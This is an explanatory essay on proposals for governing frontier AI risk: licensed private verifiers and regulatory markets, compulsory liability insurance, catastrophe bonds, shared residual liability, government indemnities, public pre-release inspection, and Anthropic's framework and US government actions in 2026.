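Clark and Hadfield illustrate their scheme with commercial drones that use AI to interpret camera images. Such AI models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which small, carefully chosen changes to an input cause a large error. In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked like a panda, but a model classified it as a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can fool a model without access to its workings, sometimes just by altering objects in front of the camera. An attack might make a drone mistake a crowded pavement for a clear place to land.

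A national aviation agency or a city would set a limit on how often such attacks may succeed. Anyone who sold or flew drones would have to use models from a developer overseen by a licensed private regulator. Los Angeles and San Francisco could accept each other's licences, so a developer would need only one private regulator for both.

The private regulator would decide how to keep drones within the limit. It might keep a secret set of attacks and require each model to withstand them before anyone flew a drone with it. Developers could not train their models just to pass the test, because they would not have seen the attacks. Clark and Hadfield also suggest that the private regulator could advise developers on making their models more robust. The same company would then both advise on a model and decide whether it passed, which could compromise the independence they ask for.

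Suppose the limit is one successful attack per 100,000 flights, and three private regulators share the market. After a year, the agency counts the successful attacks on each one's clients:

| Private regulator | Flights by its clients | Successful attacks | Attacks per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million | 30 | 0.75 |
| B | 5 million | 40 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 million | 30 | 3 |
| All | 10 million | 100 | 1 |

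The industry as a whole just meets the limit, but C's clients exceed it three times over. The agency can suspend C's licence, and the clients must then move to A or B. To make moving easy, Clark and Hadfield would require a private regulator to hand over a departing client's test sets and results.

The agency can do this because it has a hundred attacks to count. Catastrophes are too rare for the same method. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, and one verifier is so lax that its clients create a risk of 1 in 1,000. There is still a 99% chance that those clients will go ten years without a catastrophe, leaving the lax verifier with the same record as a strict one. The government would then have to judge the verifiers' methods instead of their results, but private regulators were attractive because the government is weak at judging methods.

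### Why competition should improve the methods

Making a drone's model resistant to attack costs money and can make the drone worse at its job. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the government's limit could win business from its rivals by charging clients less or burdening them less. Clark and Hadfield expect this prospect to attract investors. Safety researchers inside AI companies could leave to found private regulators and bring knowledge that no government has. Developers might also agree by contract to give a private regulator data they would be reluctant to give the state.

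In this design, private regulators compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, since all of them must achieve the same outcome. Competition should therefore make a given level of safety cheaper, but it may not raise that level. To encourage safety improvements beyond the required outcome, Clark and Hadfield suggest publishing how each private regulator performs, or temporarily reserving part of the market for regulators that make advances.

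But a verifier can most easily undercut a rival by checking less. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year in tests and safeguards, and can therefore charge $5 million a year more. If its licence is worth $40 million in future profits, leniency is profitable unless the government has at least a 1 in 8 chance each year of discovering it and revoking the licence. The chance of discovery is far lower if only a catastrophe would reveal the leniency.

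Easy switching makes this problem worse. Private regulators compete only if developers can leave an expensive or incompetent one, but the same freedom lets developers leave a strict one. For competition to lower costs without lowering standards, the government must be able to detect poor work and be willing to revoke the license of a company that does it. Clark and Hadfield accept this, warning that private regulators may otherwise compete only by lowering their standards. They cite the credit rating agencies whose generous ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They add that a private regulator losing business to a lenient competitor has a reason to report it.

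If the government pays private regulators, how it pays them also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled companies and private regulators that adapt to one another over time, and they warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn how much effort their regulator makes and adjust their conduct to it, which leaves the regulator with little reason to develop better methods. Bova and colleagues would have the government reward private regulators unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught. This gives regulators a reason to look hard, but only if the government can find what they missed.

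The 2020 paper's closest precedent for competition between regulators is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a public body called the Legal Services Board approves the organisations that regulate lawyers and oversees them against objectives set by Parliament. By 2020 it had approved nine, but Clark and Hadfield found very little competition among them and little innovation in how they regulated. Most regulated a single profession, such as solicitors or barristers, so a lawyer who wanted a different regulator would have had to retrain. Several had grown out of the old professional bodies and had changed little.

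Clients still benefited from the reform. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within six years, and were more innovative and had more satisfied customers than traditional firms. But these gains came from competition between law firms. The English experience shows that a government can supervise regulators instead of the people they regulate, but it gives little support to the claim that competing regulators will invent better methods. Clark and Hadfield blame the high cost of switching regulators, which they think better design could have reduced. Their 2026 article argues for regulatory markets without using the English example.

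### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the competing private bodies but makes participation voluntary for developers. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers. A government commission licenses the private bodies, and each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that meets one body's standards and passes an annual audit is protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It also remains liable for harm from models that it runs itself.

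Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be similarly unreasonable to hold AI developers liable for whatever people do with a general form of intelligence. Without licensed verifiers or a similar arrangement, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them.

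Ball favors neither the courts nor a single government regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens could lobby such a regulator to slow the technology down. The commission in Ball's plan would therefore license and investigate private bodies but have no broad power to make rules.

Under Ball's proposal, if one client of a private body causes a major disaster after negligent oversight, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection from lawsuits too. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. But the threat may be hard to carry out if it would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield describe a similar problem with credit rating agencies. So many financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw official approval was not credible.

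Ball's plan does less than a regulatory market to address the democratic deficit. Private bodies decide what counts as a higher standard of care, and the government sets no acceptable level of risk at the start, though Ball says lawmakers could add targets once they have data on incidents. Full protection would also remove the threat of a lawsuit for the largest harms from misuse. Ball offers a version that limits full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the protection could end altogether.

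### Fathom's version

Fathom calls its verifiers independent verification organizations, or IVOs. It bases its case on Hadfield and Clark's two deficits, which it restates in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Hadfield gave the opening talk at a workshop on designing IVOs in Paris in February 2026, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

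The basic form of Fathom's model is voluntary for developers, like Ball's. Those that opt in gain a public mark of trust and what Fathom calls "legal clarity". Unlike Ball, Fathom would have the government set the safety outcomes. The verifiers would also have to test the models themselves, with their own tools, instead of confirming that a developer had followed its stated procedures.

The developer most likely to cause a disaster may stay out of a voluntary scheme. Fathom has since changed its position, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself. For ordinary injuries and property damage, Fathom would keep the scheme voluntary and rely on market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance to attract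 developers. Its compulsory tier is now similar to the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Protection from lawsuits | Who sets the outcome | Who writes the detailed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Yes | Not part of the basic design | Government | Competing private regulators |
| Private governance (Ball) | No | Yes, for harm from users' misuse | Private bodies, with targets from lawmakers possible later | The same private bodies |
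| IVOs (Fathom, 2026) | Yes for catastrophic risks, no for other harms | "Legal clarity" as a reward for volunteers | Government | Verifiers, who choose their own tests |

### Outcomes that may be too vague to bind

The scheme depends on outcomes clear enough for a private company to work towards and for a government to enforce, but the outcome Hadfield and Clark propose for frontier AI is vague. Their example uses red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to help stop people from using models to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its work justifies "high confidence" that a model is "not vulnerable" to the best available attempts to make terrorists more capable of producing certain toxins.

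"High confidence" could mean 90% or 99.9%, and 90% allows a hundred times the chance of error. Hadfield and Clark would let a group of experts at the licensing agency decide what it means. The group would give early guidance, decide on the first applicants, and then refine the test as it learned more, adding figures where it could. Courts give meaning to phrases such as "reasonable care" in a somewhat similar way, case by case.

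Having experts at a public agency fill in the details is a fair answer to the charge that a vague outcome can never bind anyone. American nuclear regulators put numbers on their own vague phrase, "adequate protection", though not until 1986. Until the experts have filled in the details, however, a verifier that is about to lose its licence can argue that it met the standard as it understood it. The experts, rather than the legislature, would also be deciding how much risk is acceptable, a value judgement that the scheme was supposed to reserve for elected governments. They would still be more accountable than a developer's managers, because they would work for a public agency.

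Experts at a workshop on putting regulatory markets into practice found the same weakness on the government's side. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto research centre whose first director was Hadfield, held the workshop in April 2024. Hadfield writes that the 33 experts came from government, large technology companies, firms that test AI, nonprofits and universities. According to the institute, they concluded that the foundations for regulatory markets exist, but that governments still need clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and quicker procedures. They also called for licensing systems, insurance mechanisms, clear guidance, and pilot projects to test the approach.

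The institute points to Canadian companies that already use parts of the model. TELUS, a telecommunications company, worked with the firm Armilla AI to test its customer-service chatbot in two languages for performance, robustness, bias and fairness. That suggests companies will seek outside testing of an ordinary product when it suits them, but it provides little evidence about whether a government can set a limit on catastrophic risk or close down a verifier that fails to enforce that limit.

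### Too few developers for a market

Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Each private verifier needs several clients and must risk losing some if it falls behind. In a market of 1,000 companies and ten verifiers, each verifier would have 100 clients on average, and failing one would cost it about 1% of its income. With six frontier developers and three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients on average, and failing one could cost it half its income.

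A limit on market share, which Clark and Hadfield suggest to prevent monopoly, would make it hard for developers to change verifiers in so small a market. If no verifier could serve more than a third of the six developers, all three verifiers would be full, and a dissatisfied developer could switch only if another agreed to swap. If the government revoked one verifier's licence, the two developers it had served would have no verifier until the government relaxed the limit or licensed a replacement.

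Verifiers could become less dependent on frontier developers by also working in other fields. Clark and Hadfield expect private regulators to begin with a narrow licence, such as one for a single class of drone software, and then apply to cover more. Ball imagines separate private bodies for start-ups that sell AI agents, for models that anyone can download, and for robotics. A verifier with dozens of such clients could survive losing a frontier developer. Licensing verifiers in many countries would help less, because the same few companies lead frontier AI development everywhere.

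Fathom concedes that a competitive market fits its voluntary tier better than its compulsory one, and so fits least well where the risk is catastrophic. For those risks, the case for private verifiers has to rest mainly on their expertise and their ability to hire people governments cannot, and much less on the argument that competition improves methods. Fathom still wants a growing number of verifiers in both tiers, though it accepts that the choice between a single verifier and a competitive market is debatable. A single verifier would have the kind of monopoly Ball objects to in a government regulator, and would depend for its income on the developers it judged unless lawmakers funded it another way.

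## The case for compulsory insurance

A verifier that passes a dangerous model may lose its licence, but it doesn't pay for the damage. Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, would have models assessed by insurers, who do have to pay. He made the proposal in July 2026 in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished. He expects verifiers paid by developers to be lenient, and doubts that a government short of technical expertise could catch them.

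### How the requirement would work

Weil's scheme starts with a law requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. An insurer then underwrites the developer, deciding whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. It can consider how much computing power went into a model, how the model performed in safety tests and how widely people use it. It can employ the same specialists as a verifier, or hire an independent testing firm. That firm would still be paid for its assessment, but by a client that would lose money if the assessment were too generous.

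The policy would cover the developer as a whole and run for a year at a time, so ordinary updates to a model would not need a new policy. A new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model would reopen the terms. Between these events the insurer would keep monitoring the developer, because its money stays at risk until the policy ends. It could require the developer to fix a weakness as a condition of further cover, or refuse to renew. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can also refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms. That threat keeps customers careful, but victims would then get nothing from the insurer unless the law made it pay them first and recover the sum from the developer.

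Few developers would buy this much cover voluntarily, because a company that could not pay for the largest disasters itself has little to gain from insuring against them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that competition provides two other reasons for a mandate: rivals share the benefits of one developer's safety research without paying for it, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, finished this research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could gain business from a mandate.

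Supporters of verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier that manufacturers pay to test their products and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because buyers, who are usually the people a product might hurt, want a mark they can trust. With frontier AI, however, many potential victims are not customers.

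### What a premium does to a safety decision

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the law makes the developer liable for all of it. An insurer that covered the full amount would need a pure premium of

$100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million per year

Now suppose that better protection against theft of the models would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of disaster. The pure premium would fall to $50 million. If the insurer passed on the whole reduction, the developer would save a net $30 million a year.

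Without insurance, a developer with $10 billion in assets would be unable to pay most of this loss. Its own expected loss would be only $10 million a year, and halving that would save $5 million, too little to justify spending $20 million on the safeguard. The safeguard pays for itself only if the developer stands to lose at least $40 billion, because halving the risk then saves at least $20 million.

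Insurers are unlikely to sell a $100 billion policy, and Trout suggests requiring about $2 billion or more. With a $2 billion policy, the same developer would save $1 million in pure premium and $5 million in its own expected losses, still far less than the safeguard costs. The insurer could make the safeguard a condition of cover, since the developer would pay for it. But a competing insurer could win the client by dropping the condition, which is one reason Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer for the whole frontier industry.

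Actual prices would also be much higher than the pure premium. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, although the pure premium at a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full payout is only $300,000. Most of the price would reflect the insurer's uncertainty and the cost of holding capital. Weil sees a use for the surcharge, which would act as a tax on opacity because a developer could lower it by making its models easier to evaluate.

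### What lawmakers still decide

Under Weil's plan, the government sets the minimum cover and checks that insurers are solvent and follow the usual rules of conduct. Neither task requires it to judge which models are safe. But lawmakers would still be making value judgements about risk when they chose the liability rule, which harms to include and the amount of cover.

The liability rule determines how an insurer can save money. Under a negligence rule, the insurer can either make a disaster less likely or help the developer argue afterwards that it took reasonable care. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry may therefore have little interest in research that would raise the standard. Strict liability removes this problem because the developer pays no matter how careful it was.

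The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers. It would apply to harm above any of these cut-offs: 100 deaths, 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths from separate incidents would count together if one developer's models caused them within a year. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. Companies that only use the model would be exempt, and a developer could not pass its liability to them by contract.

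The bill does not require insurance, so a developer that could not pay full damages would still escape part of the cost. If a legislature required it, the cut-offs would help determine which disasters insurers had to price. Premiums would also depend on how much courts award for each death, so part of the value judgement would be made in setting damages, as it was with the lifts.

Trout compares two ways of writing the insurance mandate. In the weaker version, many AI companies must carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, and insurers may exclude whatever they like. They would almost certainly exclude biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, which can meet the legal requirement without putting any outsider's money at risk.

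Trout prefers a version in which only the few developers at the frontier must be insured, and only for specified catastrophes, but insurers may not exclude the worst ones. Cover from captives does not count, and an insurer must have a high rating for financial strength. Because the market would probably not supply $2 billion of cover per developer, Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

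A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them, so Trout expects it to charge less and invest more in safety. Having developers judge one another seems to bring back the conflict of interest that Weil wanted to remove. Trout answers that no single member would control the board. Members would also pay for one another's disasters, which gives each a reason to object to a reckless member. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that the mutual also enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents.

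### The nuclear precedent

Many of these proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and to cover the public's claims after an accident. The cover comes in layers. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
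| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million in total |
| Beyond that | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

The first layer works like ordinary insurance. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, or 0.3% of the policy limit. Trout's expected prices for AI cover are 20 to 33 times as high per dollar insured.

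Owners pay into the second layer only if damage exceeds $500 million, and then every owner contributes, regardless of whose reactor had the accident. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations caps each reactor's contribution at $24.7 million a year per accident. The owners of the 95 reactors would therefore pay at most about $2.3 billion a year, and the full $15 billion would take more than six years to collect. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner's cover is inadequate, the NRC can suspend or revoke its licence.

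Claims from the Three Mile Island accident never reached the second layer. The accident cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The episode shows that the first layer can pay people promptly, but it is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a disaster a thousand times as expensive.

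*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar form of liability for AI. It would be strict, capped, and exclusive to the developer. Because only the developer would be liable, victims would know whom to sue and insurers would know whose risk they were covering. The rules would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

The nuclear system spreads its second layer over many more payers than frontier AI has. To raise $15 billion, six developers would have to contribute $2.5 billion each. If lawmakers limited liability to the nuclear total of about $16 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion of a $100 billion disaster.

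Other proposals arrange the layers of coverage differently. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would require developers to buy private insurance, have an industry pool absorb recurring smaller losses, and have the federal government reinsure the rare extreme ones (that is, insure the insurers against them). CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop in stages and also to license independent verifiers, because their audits would give underwriters information they lack. CSIS therefore treats verifiers and insurers as partners, whereas Weil treats insurers as a replacement for verifiers.

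Another model is the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which shares the cost of extreme attacks with private insurers, up to a cap of $100 billion a year. The Treasury Department also describes one imagined attack each year and asks insurers to estimate their losses from it, as Daniel Carpenter explained in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August 2026. Trout thinks similar exercises would help with AI, because insurers are better at handling dangers they have deliberately considered.

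### When no insurer is large enough

Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about a thousand times the size of the entire nuclear fund. Weil accepts that no private pool of capital could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. Several designs would extend cover beyond what insurers will sell, though by very different amounts.

**Catastrophe bonds** cover damage with money from investors instead of insurers. Insurers already use them to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If a disaster meets the conditions set in the bond, called the trigger, some or all of the collateral goes towards the damage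 and the investors lose that money. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of the collateral a year. To accept such a poorly understood risk, they would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% per year

If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral, which is at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, with help from regulation.

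The bonds' trigger is difficult to design. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but might not correspond to a real catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but it also lets a careless developer share the cost of its failures with the others. To restore the incentive to be careful, Reti and Weil would tie each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices. The bonds would therefore also depend on honest verifiers to assess those practices.

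Under **shared residual liability**, as proposed in Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), the developer responsible for a disaster pays as much as it can, and the other frontier developers cover the rest. Riskier companies owe larger shares, set by a formula that might use computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

Suppose six equally risky developers each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and each could pay $20 billion. If one of them causes the disaster, the other five owe the remaining $80 billion, or $16 billion each. The $20 million safeguard that halves one developer's risk reduces that developer's own expected loss by only $10 million a year, so the developer won't buy it. But it also reduces the other five's expected losses by $8 million each, or $40 million in total. No single rival would pay for the safeguard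 alone, but together they have good reason to pay for it or insist on it.

Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing to audits or setting up mutual insurance, and he would exempt such safety agreements from antitrust law if necessary. The arrangement could create moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals will share the cost. Friedman would therefore normally make the responsible company use up its own funds first. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse would make everyone less safe, perhaps because it was close to a breakthrough in safety research.

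The calculation assumes that the other five could find $16 billion each just after an AI catastrophe. Reti and Weil expect such an event to cause a sharp fall in AI share prices, which would hurt these companies just when they had to pay. There would also be no bill to share unless courts found the first developer liable.

**A government indemnity** would make the state the insurer. Under the plan in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), every developer above a computing-power threshold would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take on the developer's liability for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. The fee would depend on how bad a government agency decides various disasters would be and how likely experts rate them in a survey. If the experts put the chance that a run leads to a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, for example, the fee for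 that risk would be $100 million.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most and have the strongest incentive to understate the danger. Trout proposes paying them by the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000 when the group had predicted only 15%, that answer would score well. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

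A developer could still gain more from a low fee than from a good score. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, surveying far more independent experts than developers, and fining collusion heavily. These measures seem sensible, but Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research, with more matching funds for projects that attract more contributors. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. A single developer giving $4 million would attract no matching funds. The formula rewards research that helps the whole industry, which each developer otherwise tends to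 leave to the others.

For the most extreme risks, Weil instead proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that the developer's conduct nearly caused. Trout objects that this could violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers would learn more clearly what to fix from a fee announced in advance. If awards are unpredictable, developers might decide it is safer to spend money on lawyers than on safeguards.

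### A price is not a limit

Pricing risk does not stop a developer that can afford the premium. Suppose a government decides that the public should bear no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from any one developer. A developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance would owe a pure premium of $100 million a year, compared with $10 million at the government's limit. If its models earned several billion dollars a year, it could pay and keep operating at ten times the acceptable risk.

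Some economists would see nothing wrong with that. If a developer pays for all the harm it is expected to cause and still makes a profit, the activity is presumably worth more than it costs, and a limit would forbid something useful. But this argument holds only if the premium reflects the whole loss, and a $2 billion policy covers only 2% of a $100 billion loss. The argument also assumes that paying survivors makes up for deaths, which many people would reject.

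Some of the designs contain a limit as well as a price:

| Design | What could stop a developer that is willing to pay? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory private insurance | Every insurer refuses to cover it |
| Compulsory insurance that insurers must jointly supply | Little, unless the insurers may still refuse a particular developer |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors refuse to buy, if the law makes the bonds a condition of a licence |
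| Shared residual liability | Nothing in the law, though rivals may apply pressure |
| Trout's government indemnity | Nothing, once it has joined the survey and paid the fee |
| Price-Anderson | The regulator, if cover lapses or the reactor breaks separate safety rules |

Weil welcomes the prospect that some developers might have to slow down or change direction because they cannot afford cover. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory" and would compel insurers to supply cover if necessary, which would remove much of the limit that Weil's version places on developers. Even in Weil's version, insurers would decide whom to cover based on their own capital and appetite for risk, so they might refuse a developer whose risk the public would accept, or cover one whose risk it would not.

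The Price-Anderson Act limits how much reactor owners pay after an accident, while the NRC's safety regulations govern how likely an accident may be. An AI law that copied only the insurance layers would leave out the part of the nuclear system that restricts the risk. Trout says that neither compulsory insurance nor the government indemnity is a full substitute for regulation.

A high enough price can act as a limit. An agency that valued each life at $10 million would put the loss from human extinction at $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. Under Trout's indemnity, a 1 in a million chance of extinction would then add $80 billion to the fee for a training run, which few developers could pay. At $100,000 per life, it would add $800 million, and a rich developer might pay that and go ahead. Trout notes that a government couldn't pay for extinction any more than a company could,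 so the fee for that risk works only as a tax on creating it.

A legislature could set a definite limit on risk by combining insurance with an acceptable-risk threshold. The law could, for example, forbid a developer to operate if its insurer estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at more than 1 in 10,000. Weil would already require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Elected officials would choose the limit and insurers would estimate the risk, much as in a regulatory market.

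The insurer's estimate would be least reliable for the largest disasters. An insurer whose policy covers up to $2 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has little financial reason to find out which is more likely. Weil concedes that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, but he argues that many precautions against smaller losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, also make extreme disasters less likely. He would still keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. To oversee those risks, the government would need some of the technical expertise that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

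## The cases against splitting the work

Licensed verification and compulsory insurance would both leave the checking to private organizations, under government rules. Some critics of this arrangement want a public agency to inspect the models as well as set the acceptable level of risk. Others see no need for the government to set a level, and would rely on courts, customers and investors to make developers careful.

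### A public inspector

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argues in the online journal Just Security that government review of frontier models before release should be mandatory. She writes that the purpose of a safety regime is to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", which a voluntary scheme cannot do. Emilia Javorsky has proposed a system like that of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone may sell it. Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, would also keep any model that fails a mandatory review off the market, but would let either a government centre or licensed verifiers do the review.

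One argument for a public inspector is that stopping a product is an exercise of state power. If an American agency bans a model, the developer can ask a court whether the agency had the authority and good reasons. A private verifier that withholds a legally required certificate also blocks the product, but it is a company with competitors and shareholders. Supporters of verifiers reply that the government keeps the final say, as in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. But an agency with no testers of its own has little choice but to follow the verifier.

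Some of the evidence is also secret. To find out whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, a tester has to know which facts an attacker would lack, and governments classify many of those facts. President Trump therefore signed an executive order in June 2026 directing the National Security Agency to work with several other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. But private testers can hold security clearances too. The Council on Foreign Relations published a proposal to pair an institution such as RAND, which has done classified research for decades, with civil-rights experts from nonprofits.

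Supporters of a public inspector can also point to value judgements hidden in technical work. A tester with 100 hours left must choose between checking whether a model helps with biological weapons and checking whether it helps with fraud. The right choice depends partly on how much worse a rare mass killing is than thousands of thefts. Hadfield and Clark would have governments set outcomes and private regulators choose methods, but this choice involves both. A public agency would not make the choice more scientifically, but it would answer to elected politicians. Legislators can question the agency's officials or rewrite their mandate. Voters can remove a president whose officials approved a dangerous model, but they cannot vote out a private verifier.

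Secrecy weakens that last argument. If voters cannot see the test or the pass mark, they can hardly judge the officials who apply it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the American approach quietly removes the question of who may use these models from open politics.

### Anthropic's mixed design

Amodei, who heads one of the companies that would have to obey such an inspector, wants the government to have the power to block releases but doesn't mind who does the testing. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which a qualified third party would test each model above a computing-power threshold and the government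 could block or reverse its release if it posed unacceptable risks.

Amodei thought such a law premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He expects that if Anthropic's voluntary safety policy set a rigid list of requirements for future models, for example, unimportant ones would take up 95% of the effort and some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how good frontier models had become at finding ways into computer systems.

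The third party could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the private option "regulatory markets", Hadfield and Clark's term. He would limit the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would publish a report on the four risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review. Unlike Ball's plan, the framework would not protect compliant developers from lawsuits.

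Anthropic offers several options for the blocking power. In one, an agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

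One optional safeguard against overreach would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect developers from a hostile administration, but it could let private evaluators set the acceptable-risk threshold, because the framework doesn't define "significant" numerically. Suppose one evaluator takes the word to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000. The agency could then act against a model with a 1 in 1,000 risk only if the developer had hired the second evaluator. A legislature could fix this by defining the word or dropping the safeguard. Anthropic also wants the government to build its own evaluation team, which might eventually replace the private evaluators.

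### What Washington did in June and July 2026

The government blocked two of Anthropic's models without a law that let it block releases, at a time when Anthropic was asking for such a law. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), it asked developers to submit models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release. The order said that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without statutory authority.

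On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

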